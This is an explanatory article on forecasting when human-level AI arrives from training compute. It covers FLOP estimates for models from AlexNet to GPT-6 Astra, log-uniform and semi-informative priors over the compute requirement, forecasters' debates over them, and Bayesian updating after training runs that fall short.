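# Broad log-uniform priors on the compute needed for human-level AI, and the evidence from frontier models

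## Forecasting human-level AI from training compute

Compute-based forecasting is a way of estimating when artificial intelligence will match human abilities. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system, then when developers will be able to afford that much. The method is based on a pattern from the past decade, in which neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have kept getting more capable as developers trained them with more computation and data. Nobody knows how much more computation human-level AI needs. Some forecasters have given a range that spans many powers of ten, and the debate since then has been about whether the AI systems of 2026 justify a much narrower range.

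### Counting computation

A computer trains a neural network by doing arithmetic. One addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. To train a language model, the computer feeds it text, has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the next guess will be a little better. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026), a post on the data blog of the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, gives the usual shortcut for the total:

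training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The shortcut holds for dense models, which use every parameter for each token, but needs a correction for models that use only some of them.

Forecasters compare such numbers in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. An increase from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP is three OOMs. A doubling is about 0.3 OOMs, and a fivefold increase is about 0.7.

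Training compute usually refers only to the final run that produces the model. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models, uses the term this way and leaves out the experiments that come before. By this definition, OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5. But Epoch thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

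Inference compute is the computation needed to run a model after training. Of the six operations per parameter in the shortcut, about two go into making the prediction and four into correcting the parameters, so the 100-billion-parameter model needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token at inference, or 2 × 10¹⁴ for a thousand-token answer. Three billion such answers would use as much computation as the training did. Short answers therefore take little compute, but newer models write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer or act, and Ege Erdil, a former Epoch researcher, expects inference compute to matter a good deal. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) put the computing power of a human brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or roughly 10²⁵ for all the brains in the world. All of Nvidia's data-centre chips provided about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second at the end of 2024. If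 an AI worker needs as much computation as a human one, developers could finish training a human-level system long before they had enough chips to deploy it widely.

### Better algorithms and effective compute

As training methods improve, the same result takes less computation. Forecasters account for this algorithmic progress by using effective compute, the amount of computation that older algorithms would have needed to get the same result. For example, if the training methods of 2026 need a third of the operations that those of 2025 needed for a given ability, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 amounts to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute in 2025 terms. Any figure for effective compute needs a base year, because the same run would have a higher figure in 2020 terms.

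Raw training compute can mislead if it isn't adjusted for algorithmic progress. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but it was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had.

Erdil doubts the concept of effective compute, which treats better software as reducing the compute needed by the same factor at every level of ability. Erdil argues that most of the important innovations work only at large scale, and that researchers need large amounts of compute to discover them. If that is right, converting between the algorithms of neighbouring years may be sound enough, but converting across ten orders of magnitude is mostly guesswork. A forecaster also cannot assume that algorithms would keep improving at the old pace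 after growth in computing power had slowed.

### Where the landmark systems stand

Large AI companies publish few details of their training, so most figures for training compute are estimates. When Epoch knows the hardware, it estimates compute by multiplying the number of chips, the length of the run, the peak speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed achieved in practice.

AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the current wave of neural networks in 2012, trained for five to six days on two gaming graphics cards. Each card could perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹² operations a second, and if they averaged a third of that, the total was about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, in its largest training run so far. If each of 100,000 chips sustained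 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 10⁷ seconds, a little under four months. The published estimate is also close to 10²⁷ FLOP. It appears in Bhatia (2026), *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian version of an article for The New York Times, and Info Data attributes the numbers to Epoch.

| System | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Power of ten | Source of estimate |
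|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | about 5 × 10¹⁷ | 17.7 | calculation above |
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 19.3 | Bhatia |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5 × 10²¹ | 21.7 | Bhatia |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 24.4 | Bhatia |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 25.3 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 25.8 | Epoch AI |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 26.7 | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 26.7 | Epoch AI |
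| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10²⁷ | just under 27 | Bhatia |

To show how early increases in training compute improved the output, Bhatia had three of these models continue the same opening about what Albert Einstein is known for. GPT-1 produced an absurd telephone call between Albert and a woman named Veronica. GPT-2 stayed on the subject but falsely wrote that Einstein studied at the University of Vienna. GPT-3.5, trained with five orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-1, wrote a mostly sensible paragraph on relativity and the Nobel Prize.

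The estimates are rough, but not rough enough to change that picture. When Epoch AI knows neither a model's hardware nor its size, it infers the training compute from test scores. It checked this method against models with known figures and found an average error of a factor of 2.2, or a third of an order of magnitude. The upper end is less certain, because Bhatia's series contains only OpenAI's models and a rival may have trained something larger. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, argue that companies should have to report their computing power, which they already track.

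### The three steps of a forecast

In *AI Timelines* (2023), a written debate with fellow forecaster Ege Erdil, Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo reduced the question of when transformative AI would arrive to how much compute it needs and when developers will have that much.

First the forecaster estimates the compute requirement: the least training compute that would yield human-level AI with the algorithms of a stated year. Then comes a projection of how much effective compute the largest training run will have in each later year. The forecast date is the point where the second passes the first. With steady growth this is a line of arithmetic:

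years to wait = (log₁₀ R − log₁₀ C) / (g + a)

In a hypothetical example, human-level AI requires 10³¹ FLOP with 2026 algorithms, and the largest training run today uses 10²⁷ FLOP. If training compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and better algorithms add 0.5, roughly a threefold gain, the gap of four orders of magnitude closes in 4 / (0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 3.3 years. Some forecasters treat algorithmic progress as lowering the requirement instead of raising effective compute. This gives the same date, but doing both would count the progress twice.

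Nobody knows the exact value of R, so forecasters spread probability over many possible values. The chance that human-level AI has become trainable by a given year is the probability that R is below that year's effective compute. The forecast therefore depends as much on the shape of the distribution as on its middle.

Estimating the compute requirement is by far the hardest part of the forecast. Some forecasters start from biological anchors, which are estimates based on the computation in a human lifetime or in evolution. In the debate *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo put the middle of his range a few orders of magnitude below Cotra's, partly because he trusted the comparison with the brain less. They also disagreed about the length of the tasks that a model must practise. Someone balancing a broom learns within a second whether it is going well, while someone running a company may wait months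 or years. If every training example had to be a long task, training would need vastly more compute. Kokotajlo guessed that a developer could manage with 100 trillion predictions of the next moment plus 100 million tasks of a million seconds each. If a moment is one second, adding the long tasks doubles the total. Making all 100 trillion examples a million seconds long would instead require a million times as much as the short predictions alone. Cotra and Kokotajlo, both well informed, therefore disagree by orders of magnitude over an assumption about how models learn, which no measurement of computing power could settle.

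The projection of compute supply rests on firmer data. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, which together give about fivefold annual growth in compute. The compute used in OpenAI's largest training runs has grown more slowly, increasing about 48-fold from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Astra in September 2026, or threefold a year. Starting from 10²⁷ FLOP, four more years of fivefold annual growth would lead to 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, while threefold annual growth would lead to only 8 × 10²⁸.

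The faster rate will be hard to sustain. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, so the compute used in the largest runs can grow faster only while leading companies take a rising share of the world's chips or train for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the past growth in training compute to longer runs and expects the lengthening to stop around 2027. It also notes that once the top laboratories hold most of the chips, their growth will depend on total production. Electricity is less of a constraint. Epoch AI estimates that planned data-centre campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, and that a network of sites across the United States could support runs of up to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects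 one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 runs of GPT-4's size each month by the end of 2027, or nearly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a month.

These forecasts assume that a lack of compute is what prevents human-level AI. In the 2023 debate, Erdil gave only a 50% chance that in thirty years he would judge a compute-based model to have captured all or most of what mattered. If the model turned out to be wrong in an important way, he expected human-level AI to take substantially longer, because he saw no other clear path to it.

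### What counts as arrival

Forecasters attach their dates to different milestones, and two forecasts that seem to clash may simply be about different events.

Human-level AI is the loosest of these terms. It means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task about as well as a capable person. Many people use artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to mean much the same thing. Axios reported that when OpenAI launched Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether the model met their own definition. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Astra's successor GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Brockman and Epoch may be using different standards rather than disagreeing about what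 the models can do.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects. It is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It could come before AI can do every job, if automated research sped up the economy enough. It could also come after human-level AI, if businesses and governments were slow to adopt AI.

Full automation of remote work means that AI can do everything people now do in jobs that need only a computer. Erdil favours this milestone, which has a measurable economic size. He estimates that wages for such work total about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and perhaps $20 trillion worldwide. The 2023 debate used a slightly weaker version, automation of 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote, and the three participants' median estimates still ranged from 4 to 40 years. Erdil also points out that no benchmark captures the ability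 to automate remote work, so rising test scores can't show when the milestone has been reached.

Full automation of all labour covers remote work as well as physical work such as nursing, plumbing and harvesting. It therefore cannot come before the full automation of remote work, and it may come much later because it also requires building robots.

### The dispute

Forecasters disagree about how much the table of landmark systems should change estimates of R. Some hold a broad log-uniform prior, which gives every order of magnitude between two bounds the same probability, and would keep most of its width. Their critics argue that since a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP already comes close to doing complex professional work on its own, it makes little sense to keep treating a requirement of 10⁴⁰ FLOP as being as likely as one of 10²⁹. Defenders answer that the compute needed for the abilities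 a model has is little guide to the compute needed for those it lacks, and that bringing the best models up to an employer's standard could take one more order of magnitude of compute or ten.

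## The log-uniform prior and the reasons for holding it

A prior is the set of probabilities a forecaster starts with before considering some evidence. Here the evidence in dispute is how capable today's models are, so the prior is what someone could reasonably believe about the compute requirement R without having used one. Some forecasters who favour a broad range don't commit to the log-uniform form. Erdil, for instance, speaks only of a "wider prior", which need not be log-uniform.

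### The definition

Let a be the lowest value the forecaster thinks possible for R, and b the highest. The log-uniform density is

f(x) = 1 / (x ln(b/a)) for x between a and b

and zero everywhere else. Adding up the density between two points c and d inside the range gives

P(c ≤ R ≤ d) = log₁₀(d/c) / log₁₀(b/a)

Only the ratio of d to c matters, so each order of magnitude gets a probability of 1/log₁₀(b/a), wherever in the range it lies.

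A log-uniform distribution with bounds of 0.1 and 10 gives the range from 0.1 to 1 the same probability as the range from 1 to 10. This is easily misread as making every value equally likely. SciPy's *Log-Uniform Distribution*, a manual page for a popular Python library, describes 0.1, 1 and 10 as equally likely under these bounds. Taken literally, that is wrong, since the density at 0.1 is a hundred times the density at 10.

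The mean of such a distribution is a poor guide to it, and medians and percentiles are more useful. With bounds of a = 10²⁴ and b = 10⁴¹ FLOP, the median is the square root of ab, or about 3 × 10³². The mean, by the formula in CEA's *Log Uniform Law*, is (b − a)/ln(b/a), or about 2.6 × 10³⁹. The mean is nearly seven orders of magnitude higher because the largest values dominate the average, and R has only a 9% chance of exceeding it.

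### Ignorance of scale

A uniform prior over the number of FLOP, from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹, implies more confidence than someone with no idea how much compute human-level AI needs would plausibly have. Nine tenths of the numbers in that range are larger than 10⁴⁰, so a forecaster with this prior would be 90% sure that human-level AI needs more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and would put the chance that 10³⁰ is enough at one in a hundred billion.

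The argument for the log-uniform form is that someone ignorant of the scale of a quantity should hold the same beliefs whatever unit it comes in. Engineers sometimes count training compute in petaFLOP-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and nothing about the difficulty of building AI depends on which unit they pick. Suppose p is the density in one unit, and a second unit is k times smaller, so that x becomes y = kx. The density in the new unit is p(y/k)/k. If the forecaster's ignorance is to look the same in both, then

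p(y/k)/k = p(y) for every k

and setting y = k gives p(k) = p(1)/k. The density has to fall in proportion to 1/x, which is the log-uniform shape.

A log-uniform prior also stays log-uniform when it is converted from one quantity to a related one. If developers increase the training data in proportion to the number of parameters, training compute grows as the square of the parameter count. A forecaster who gives every order of magnitude of parameters the same probability will then do the same for compute. An ordinary uniform prior lacks this property, because treating all parameter counts as equally likely would make some amounts of compute more likely than others.

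### What the bounds do

Scale invariance alone doesn't produce a usable prior, because no log-uniform distribution can cover all positive numbers. Probabilities must add up to one, but the integral of 1/x from a to b is ln(b/a), which grows without limit as b rises or as a falls towards zero. *Choosing priors*, a set of statistics notes, raises the same problem with uniform priors in general. It adds that bounds are themselves a strong assumption, because they make values just inside infinitely more likely than values just outside.

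The forecaster therefore needs some knowledge to set the bounds, and biology is a natural source. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second does roughly 10²⁴ in thirty years, which is a possible lower bound. Cotra's 2020 estimate of the computation in evolution gives an upper bound of 10⁴¹. A forecaster who thinks 10³⁶ would surely be enough can lower the upper bound by five orders of magnitude.

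| Bounds (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude | Probability of each | Chance that R is below 10³⁰ | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ | 17 | 5.9% | 35% | 3 × 10³² | 2 × 10³⁹ |
| 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ | 12 | 8.3% | 50% | 10³⁰ | 6 × 10³⁴ |

Lowering the prior's upper bound raises the probability that 10³⁰ FLOP is enough from about a third to a half, and reduces the median by a factor of more than 300. Both changes come from a judgement about whether a brute-force method that nobody will try could need 10⁴⁰ FLOP, rather than from observing any AI system.

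The higher upper limit is also open to dispute. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether the estimate accounts for the compute needed to run the training environment. Storing text or running an Atari game takes little compute compared with training the model, but simulating a world rich enough for intelligence to evolve in could take a great deal, and an estimate that leaves this out isn't an upper bound. If the environment added six orders of magnitude, the range would span 23 orders, each with 4.3% of the probability, and the chance that R is below 10³⁰ would fall to 26%. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* reviews criticisms of the 10⁴¹ figure and tries to re-estimate it from thermodynamics.

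A forecaster can soften the hard edge at b by reserving, say, 10% for the possibility that R lies above b or that no amount of compute would be enough. Spreading the other 90% evenly over the 17 orders of magnitude gives each 5.3%. This is only a partial remedy, because the forecaster still has to choose how much probability to reserve.

### Davidson's version

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) offers a way to represent ignorance of scale without an upper bound. Davidson asks what someone would believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began in earnest, and had since learned only that nobody had built AGI and, from annual reports, how much time, labour and compute the field had used.

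The method treats each increase in effort as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. Laplace's classic rule for such cases puts the chance that the next trial succeeds at 1/(N + 2) after N failures. Applied to calendar years, it gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the rule starts from a 50% chance on the first trial. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that researchers using this rule in 1956 would have had to put the chance of AGI within ten years at 91%. Davidson replaces the 50% with a much lower probability based on the record of other ambitious technologies. In his preferred version, the chance of success starts at 1/100 and falls to 1/200 after a hundred failures.

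When the input is compute, one trial is a 1% rise in the largest amount anyone has used to develop an AI system. Davidson counts percentage increases rather than absolute ones because only percentage increases reflect deep uncertainty about the order of magnitude of effort required. People hold the log-uniform prior for the same reason, and the effect is similar because every order of magnitude contains about 231 trials.

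Davidson's distribution over the compute needed is beta-geometric, not log-uniform. Each failure lowers the chance of success on the next trial, so the probability is highest for the orders of magnitude just above the starting point and then declines gradually, with a long tail instead of an upper bound. Suppose, for illustration, that the first 1% increase in compute has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. Then the first order of magnitude gets 19% of the probability, the second gets 13%, and the tenth gets just over 2%, whereas a log-uniform prior would give all ten the same.

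Davidson's central compute estimate depends heavily on where the count of failures begins. Half its weight goes to a late start, when the computation needed to run a human brain first became affordable. Starting there excludes earlier failures, which has roughly the same effect as a lower bound.

His central estimate from compute trials is a 15% chance of AGI by 2036, against 4% from calendar years. Compute gives the higher figure because he expected it to grow fast, so that many trials would occur within a few years. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2020, about 160 compute trials occur each year. The first-trial probability matters even more, and plausible choices move the compute estimate from 2% to 22%. Combining the three inputs, with some weight on AGI being impossible, he arrived at 8% by 2036, within a range of 1% to 18%. He also concluded that the failure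 to build AGI so far is weak evidence against its arriving soon. To get below about 5%, a forecaster would need to have expected before research began that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

The isolated forecaster knows nothing about what AI systems can do. In 2022 Epoch AI gave this as a reason to think the forecaster's near-term probabilities were too high, since AI systems then fell far short of AGI. Ignoring the capabilities of 2026 models could instead make those probabilities too low.

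### The argument under Karnofsky's post

Davidson wrote his report for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which also published Cotra's report on biological anchors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, attacked Cotra's report in an imaginary dialogue. Holden Karnofsky, one of the foundation's leaders, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*.

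Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagree partly about whether evolution's computation, here put at 10⁴³ operations, is relevant to the question. Yudkowsky thinks it isn't, because people who design AI use computation so differently from evolution. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. Karnofsky replies that power would be an interesting yardstick if AI had improved steadily as it used more power, as it has with computation. He accepts that 10⁴³ is a bad median, but he treats such figures as soft upper bounds because he thinks researchers can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. He argues that by the time a brute-force approach is affordable, someone will probably have tried it or found a cheaper one.

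A bound doesn't determine how to spread the probability below it, and commenters on the post discussed this. One sceptical commenter saw no way to derive a date from 10⁴³. Nobody will be able to do that much computation soon. Another commenter quoted figures implying that a computer running on the Sun's entire output, at 6 billion operations per joule, would need more than three months to do it.

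A defender of the figure replied with a hypothetical in which every government bans AI experiments larger than ten times the current record, and someone then proves that a hundred times the record would be enough for human-level AI. Nobody would ever run the hundredfold experiment, but people should still expect human-level AI sooner than before, because if a hundred times the record is enough, ten times might be too, or might become enough after a decade of research.

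The sceptic didn't think this applied to larger gaps. Programmers often find tenfold savings, but saving a factor of 10¹⁰ nearly always means switching to a different class of algorithm, and the compute the old algorithm needed can't then be used to estimate what the new one needs. The sceptic asked whether anything would change if the estimate for evolution had been 10⁶⁰.

Another commenter stated the log-uniform view outright. If 20 orders of magnitude lie between the present and the limit, a typical order gets about 5% of the probability. With 40 it gets 2.5%, and a factor of two is a large change. Someone who believes that 10²³ FLOP would not be enough and 10⁴³ would, and knows nothing else, should put the chance that 10³³ is enough at 50%. The commenter would apply the rule to any unknown number between two such bounds, including "the mass of a random object in the universe." The commenter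 also argued that in computer science the discovery of a very slow algorithm is often a sign that a fast one exists, and that reductions on the scale of 10⁴⁰ to 10³⁰ are routine. This claim was based mostly on experience with traditional problems, such as those about graphs, and the commenter admitted to having much less data for machine learning.

The sceptic found this reasoning wild. For some simple problems, mathematicians know both how much computation the naive method takes and the least that any method could take, and that minimum needn't be anywhere near the middle of the range. Worse, the bound comes from evolution, while the hope of reaching human level within the next few orders of magnitude of compute rests on neural networks, which could stop improving and never reach human level however large they grew. On that view, the near-term probability should come from what is known about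 neural networks, and changing the estimate of evolution's compute shouldn't affect it.

The defenders are right about the bound. R is a minimum, so it can be no higher than 10⁴³ if rerunning evolution would work with that much compute, even if the method that needs the least compute is nothing like evolution. The sceptic has a good point about the shape of the prior. With bounds of 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹, the flat prior gives the first four orders of magnitude 24% of the probability. If the probability per order of magnitude instead falls in a straight line from its peak at the bottom to zero at the top, they get 42%. If it rises in a straight line from zero at the bottom to its peak at the top, they get less than 6%. All three priors fit the same bounds, so choosing between them takes some knowledge of how algorithms improve.

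The commenter who stated the rule presented it only as a first guess. Giving 20% to the next four orders of magnitude was "a fine prima facie estimate" for someone with this single consideration, but nobody has only that. The log-uniform prior is also a convenient approximation across twenty orders of magnitude, which the commenter would abandon over a wider range. For a quantity known to lie between 2 to the power 2¹⁰ and 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, the commenter would guess a median near 2 to the power 2⁵⁰, where a log-uniform prior gives 2 to the power 2⁹⁹. For numbers that large, even the exponent needs a logarithmic scale. The commenter also thought an unknown number much more likely to fall between 10¹¹ and 10¹⁶ than between 10²⁶ and 10³¹, though a log-uniform prior covering both ranges would give them equal probability.

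### Twelve extra orders of magnitude

Kokotajlo reached an upper bound by a different route in 2021. He asked what developers could build if they kept the ideas of 2020 but had twelve more orders of magnitude of compute, or about 10³⁵ FLOP for a project. He sketched five projects:

- a game-playing system scaled up enormously
- a giant language model, followed by an evolutionary search for programs that make use of it
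- artificial life, evolved until it becomes intelligent
- engineering simulations, with evolutionary search over the designs
- a network modelled on a scanned human brain, with selection to fill in whatever the scan missed

If at least one of these would very probably lead to transformative AI, most of the probability for R should be below 10³⁵. Kokotajlo put the chance at 90%, then lowered it to 80% after hearing objections. Cotra had given about 50% to the same twelve orders of magnitude.

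Kokotajlo didn't expect anyone to have 10³⁵ FLOP soon, and he was interested in the first half of the range. Spreading 80% probability evenly over twelve orders of magnitude gives the first six 40%, while spreading 50% gives them 25%. He thought the first six should get about as much probability as the second six, and he was confident that if six were enough, transformative AI would come by 2030. He also argued against accepting the 80% but giving only 20% to the first six orders. That would put 60% on the seventh through twelfth orders and require far more confidence in eleven orders than in thirteen. He found such a sharp peak implausible given how little anyone knew.

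The reply was that showing how to make something for 10¹² dollars shouldn't change anyone's mind about whether it can be made for 10⁶. Kokotajlo had built his scenarios to use 10¹² times the compute, and on this view he should have described them with less if they would work with less.

He answered with an analogy. Suppose someone hears that a town is planning a bridge and guesses that it will take between 10² and 10⁹ tons of steel. They then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. This rules out almost everything above that figure, and they should spread the lost probability across all the smaller amounts rather than concentrate it just below the record. By the same logic, good evidence against the highest values of R should raise the probability of the lowest values.

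Another critic used two coins to show why this can fail. A player scores 1 if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the player scores 2 if the second coin lands heads and 3 if it lands tails. The three scores start at 50%, 25% and 25%. The player then sees that the second coin is heads, which rules out a 3. Sharing the lost 25% in proportion would raise the chance of a 1 to 67%. But the first coin is still fair, so the chance of a 1 stays at 50% and the whole 25% goes to a 2. The same could be true of compute. If human-level AI at four extra orders of magnitude depends on some surprise in how abilities combine, then learning that brute force would succeed at twelve reveals little about that surprise.

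Kokotajlo granted that the structure was possible but doubted that it fitted the case. He thought the hypothesis that current methods scale covers everything from one extra order of magnitude upwards, and his scenarios would have worked nearly as well with ten or eleven extra orders as with twelve. The critic eventually accepted that the low end should gain some probability, though less than its proportional share, which seems right. The bridge example works because we know nothing about the bridge except its possible sizes, whereas AI forecasters usually have separate reasons for the probability they give to the next few orders of magnitude.

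Two other objections challenged the 80% itself. A reviewer who admired the question thought that the five sketches listed inputs but not results. Ten thousand rounds of testing and a hundred million both sound like a lot, but nobody knows what either would achieve. Another commenter asked why, if a simulated human brain could work, nobody had managed to simulate a worm. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and by the commenter's arithmetic a comparable search over simulated worms would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or around $3 of computing. Kokotajlo suggested that worms may be harder per neuron, because evolution could tune each of the 302 individually, but he lowered his confidence in the brain project. Even at a hundred times the cost, the worm search would take only $300 of computing. If there is an obstacle, it is probably missing knowledge, which a prior over compute alone does not include.

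### Early dates and late ones

A forecaster can hold a broad prior and still expect human-level AI soon, as Kokotajlo's use of one shows. Suppose a forecaster adopts the 17-order prior when the largest training run is at its lower bound of 10²⁴ FLOP, so there are no failures to account for yet. Suppose also that effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year for five years, then by 0.3 a year as money and chips run short. The first five years cover six orders of magnitude and carry a 35% chance of success. The median wait is 13 years, but there is a 10% chance of waiting more than 36 years because compute grows so slowly after the first five.

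If the top of the range is 10³⁶, the chance of success within five years rises to 50%, and the 90th-percentile wait falls to 21 years. A forecaster who is unsure of the scale gives early arrival a far higher probability than one who is confident that the requirement is high. For example, someone who feels sure that R is near 10³⁵, with a bell curve whose standard deviation is one order of magnitude, would put the chance of success in the first five years at less than one in a million.

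## How evidence should change a broad prior

Forecasters can learn about the compute requirement R from whether a trained model reached human level and from what it can do. Its abilities may suggest how much more compute is needed. The non-arrival update uses only the failure to reach human level, and removes the probability placed on amounts of compute that developers have already tried. The capability update also uses the model's abilities.

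Both are applications of Bayes' rule. The forecaster multiplies the prior probability of each value of R by its likelihood, the probability of seeing this evidence if R had that value, and then rescales the results to add up to one. In the examples below, the prior is log-uniform from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, R refers to 2026 algorithms, and the likelihoods are illustrative.

### When the largest run falls short

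Suppose developers train models with 10²⁷ FLOP and none of them reaches human level. The prior gave 5.9% to each of its 17 orders of magnitude, so the failure rules out the lowest three, which held 17.6% of the probability. The other 14 are still equally likely, now at 7.1% each. The chance that the next three orders will be enough is therefore 21.4%, up from 17.6% under the prior.

The median rises too, from 10³²·⁵ to 10³⁴ FLOP. Success between 10²⁷ and 10³⁰ FLOP is now more likely than it was before the failure, but the total chance that 10³⁰ FLOP is enough has fallen from 6/17, or 35%, to 21%, because the earlier figure included the three orders of magnitude that have since failed.

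For a prior with an upper bound of 10ᵇ, the general formula after a failure at 10ᵏ is

P(R ≤ 10ᶜ) = (c − k) / (b − k)

Each failure raises the chance of success in the next order of magnitude. The chance is 1/17 at the start, 1/14 after failure at 10²⁷, 1/7 after failure at 10³⁴, and 100% after failure at 10⁴⁰, since only one order remains.

In the trial-based method that Davidson prefers, the chance of success falls with each failure instead. In the earlier illustration, it is 19% for the first order of magnitude and 12% for the fourth if the first three have failed. It falls because Davidson's method treats each failure as evidence that the problem is hard, whereas a failure under the log-uniform prior only rules out part of a finite range. Davidson recommends the log-uniform form to people who are confident that some large amount of compute would be enough, because his own method can't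 spread probability evenly up to an end-point. How a forecaster should interpret a failure therefore depends on how much they trust the upper bound.

A forecaster who trusts the prior's upper bound less can reserve 10% of the probability for values above it. After a failure at 10²⁷ FLOP, the next three orders of magnitude hold 18.9% of the probability and the reserve has grown to 11.9%. The reserve changes the forecast only modestly at this point, but its effect becomes large later. If every run up to 10³⁸ FLOP failed, the probability of success within three more orders of magnitude would be 100% without the reserve and 61% with it.

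Davidson tried a log-uniform prior of this kind as an alternative to his main method. It ran from 10²¹ FLOP, the computation needed to run a human brain for two weeks, to 10⁴¹ FLOP, with 20% of the probability reserved for higher values. Each order of magnitude therefore started with 4%. By his count, training runs up to 2020 had ruled out 2.7 orders, which raised the rest to about 4.5% each. The chance of AGI by 2036 then depended on how many more orders developers would cover by that year. It was 15% if they spent $100 million on the largest run and 29% if they spent $100 billion. The spending assumption affected the result much more than the evidence from past training runs did.

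### How much a failed run rules out

The calculation above treats 10²⁷ FLOP as a sharp cut-off, which is too simple. R is a minimum, and one developer's failure doesn't prove that nobody could have succeeded with the same amount of compute. The developer may have chosen poor data or missed a technique that already existed.

Older runs are even weaker evidence. If GPT-4 fell short in 2023 with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the requirement with 2023 algorithms was higher than that. But if better algorithms have since cut the requirement threefold each year, that failure implies only that the 2026 requirement is above about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. A forecaster who treated all past runs as tests of current algorithms would rule out requirements that are still possible.

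There is also reason to rule out some amounts of compute larger than developers have tried. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, argued that if slightly larger runs could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have paid for one, or at least have trained models with a massive economic impact. Cotra's reference point was AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II and was trained with about 10²³ FLOP for roughly $1 million. Cotra set the probability below 10²³ FLOP to about zero, assumed no evidence against values above 10²⁷ FLOP, and had the strength of the evidence decline steadily with each order of magnitude in between.

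This discount removed about 30% of the probability in the distribution based on a human lifetime's computation, and about 10% in one that assumed a model could learn from short tasks. Cotra's other distributions lost less than 5%. Cotra also gave less weight to distributions that had lost more probability.

The four-order discount suited 2020, when companies could have spent thousands of times more than AlphaStar cost. Starting the same discount at 10²⁷ would leave the next three orders with only 9.4% of the probability. But a developer at the scale of GPT-6 Astra has much less room to increase spending when the prospects look good. If the discount covers only one order, the next three have 18.5%. The part of Cotra's argument about economic impact also concerns what models can do, and it weakens once models earn a lot of money.

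Epoch AI used a different gradual correction in a 2023 forecasting model built on its Direct Approach, which estimates how much compute a language model would need to produce work that a judge could hardly tell from a human expert's. The approach uses a scaling law, a formula fitted to past training runs that predicts how a model's errors shrink as its parameters and training data increase. As the errors shrink, a judge needs more text to tell the model from the expert. Epoch's default 80% range for the required length of text was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, chosen with scientific papers in mind.

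When Epoch published the model, the largest training run had used about 10²⁵ FLOP and had not produced transformative AI. Instead of cutting the distribution off there, Epoch treated the arrival of transformative AI as a random event that becomes more frequent as the largest run grows. R in this model is the scale at which the expected wait is one year. If the largest run stays at C₁ FLOP for t₁ years, then at C₂ for t₂ years, and so on, the probability of seeing no arrival is

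exp(−[t₁(C₁/R)⁰·³ + t₂(C₂/R)⁰·³ + …])

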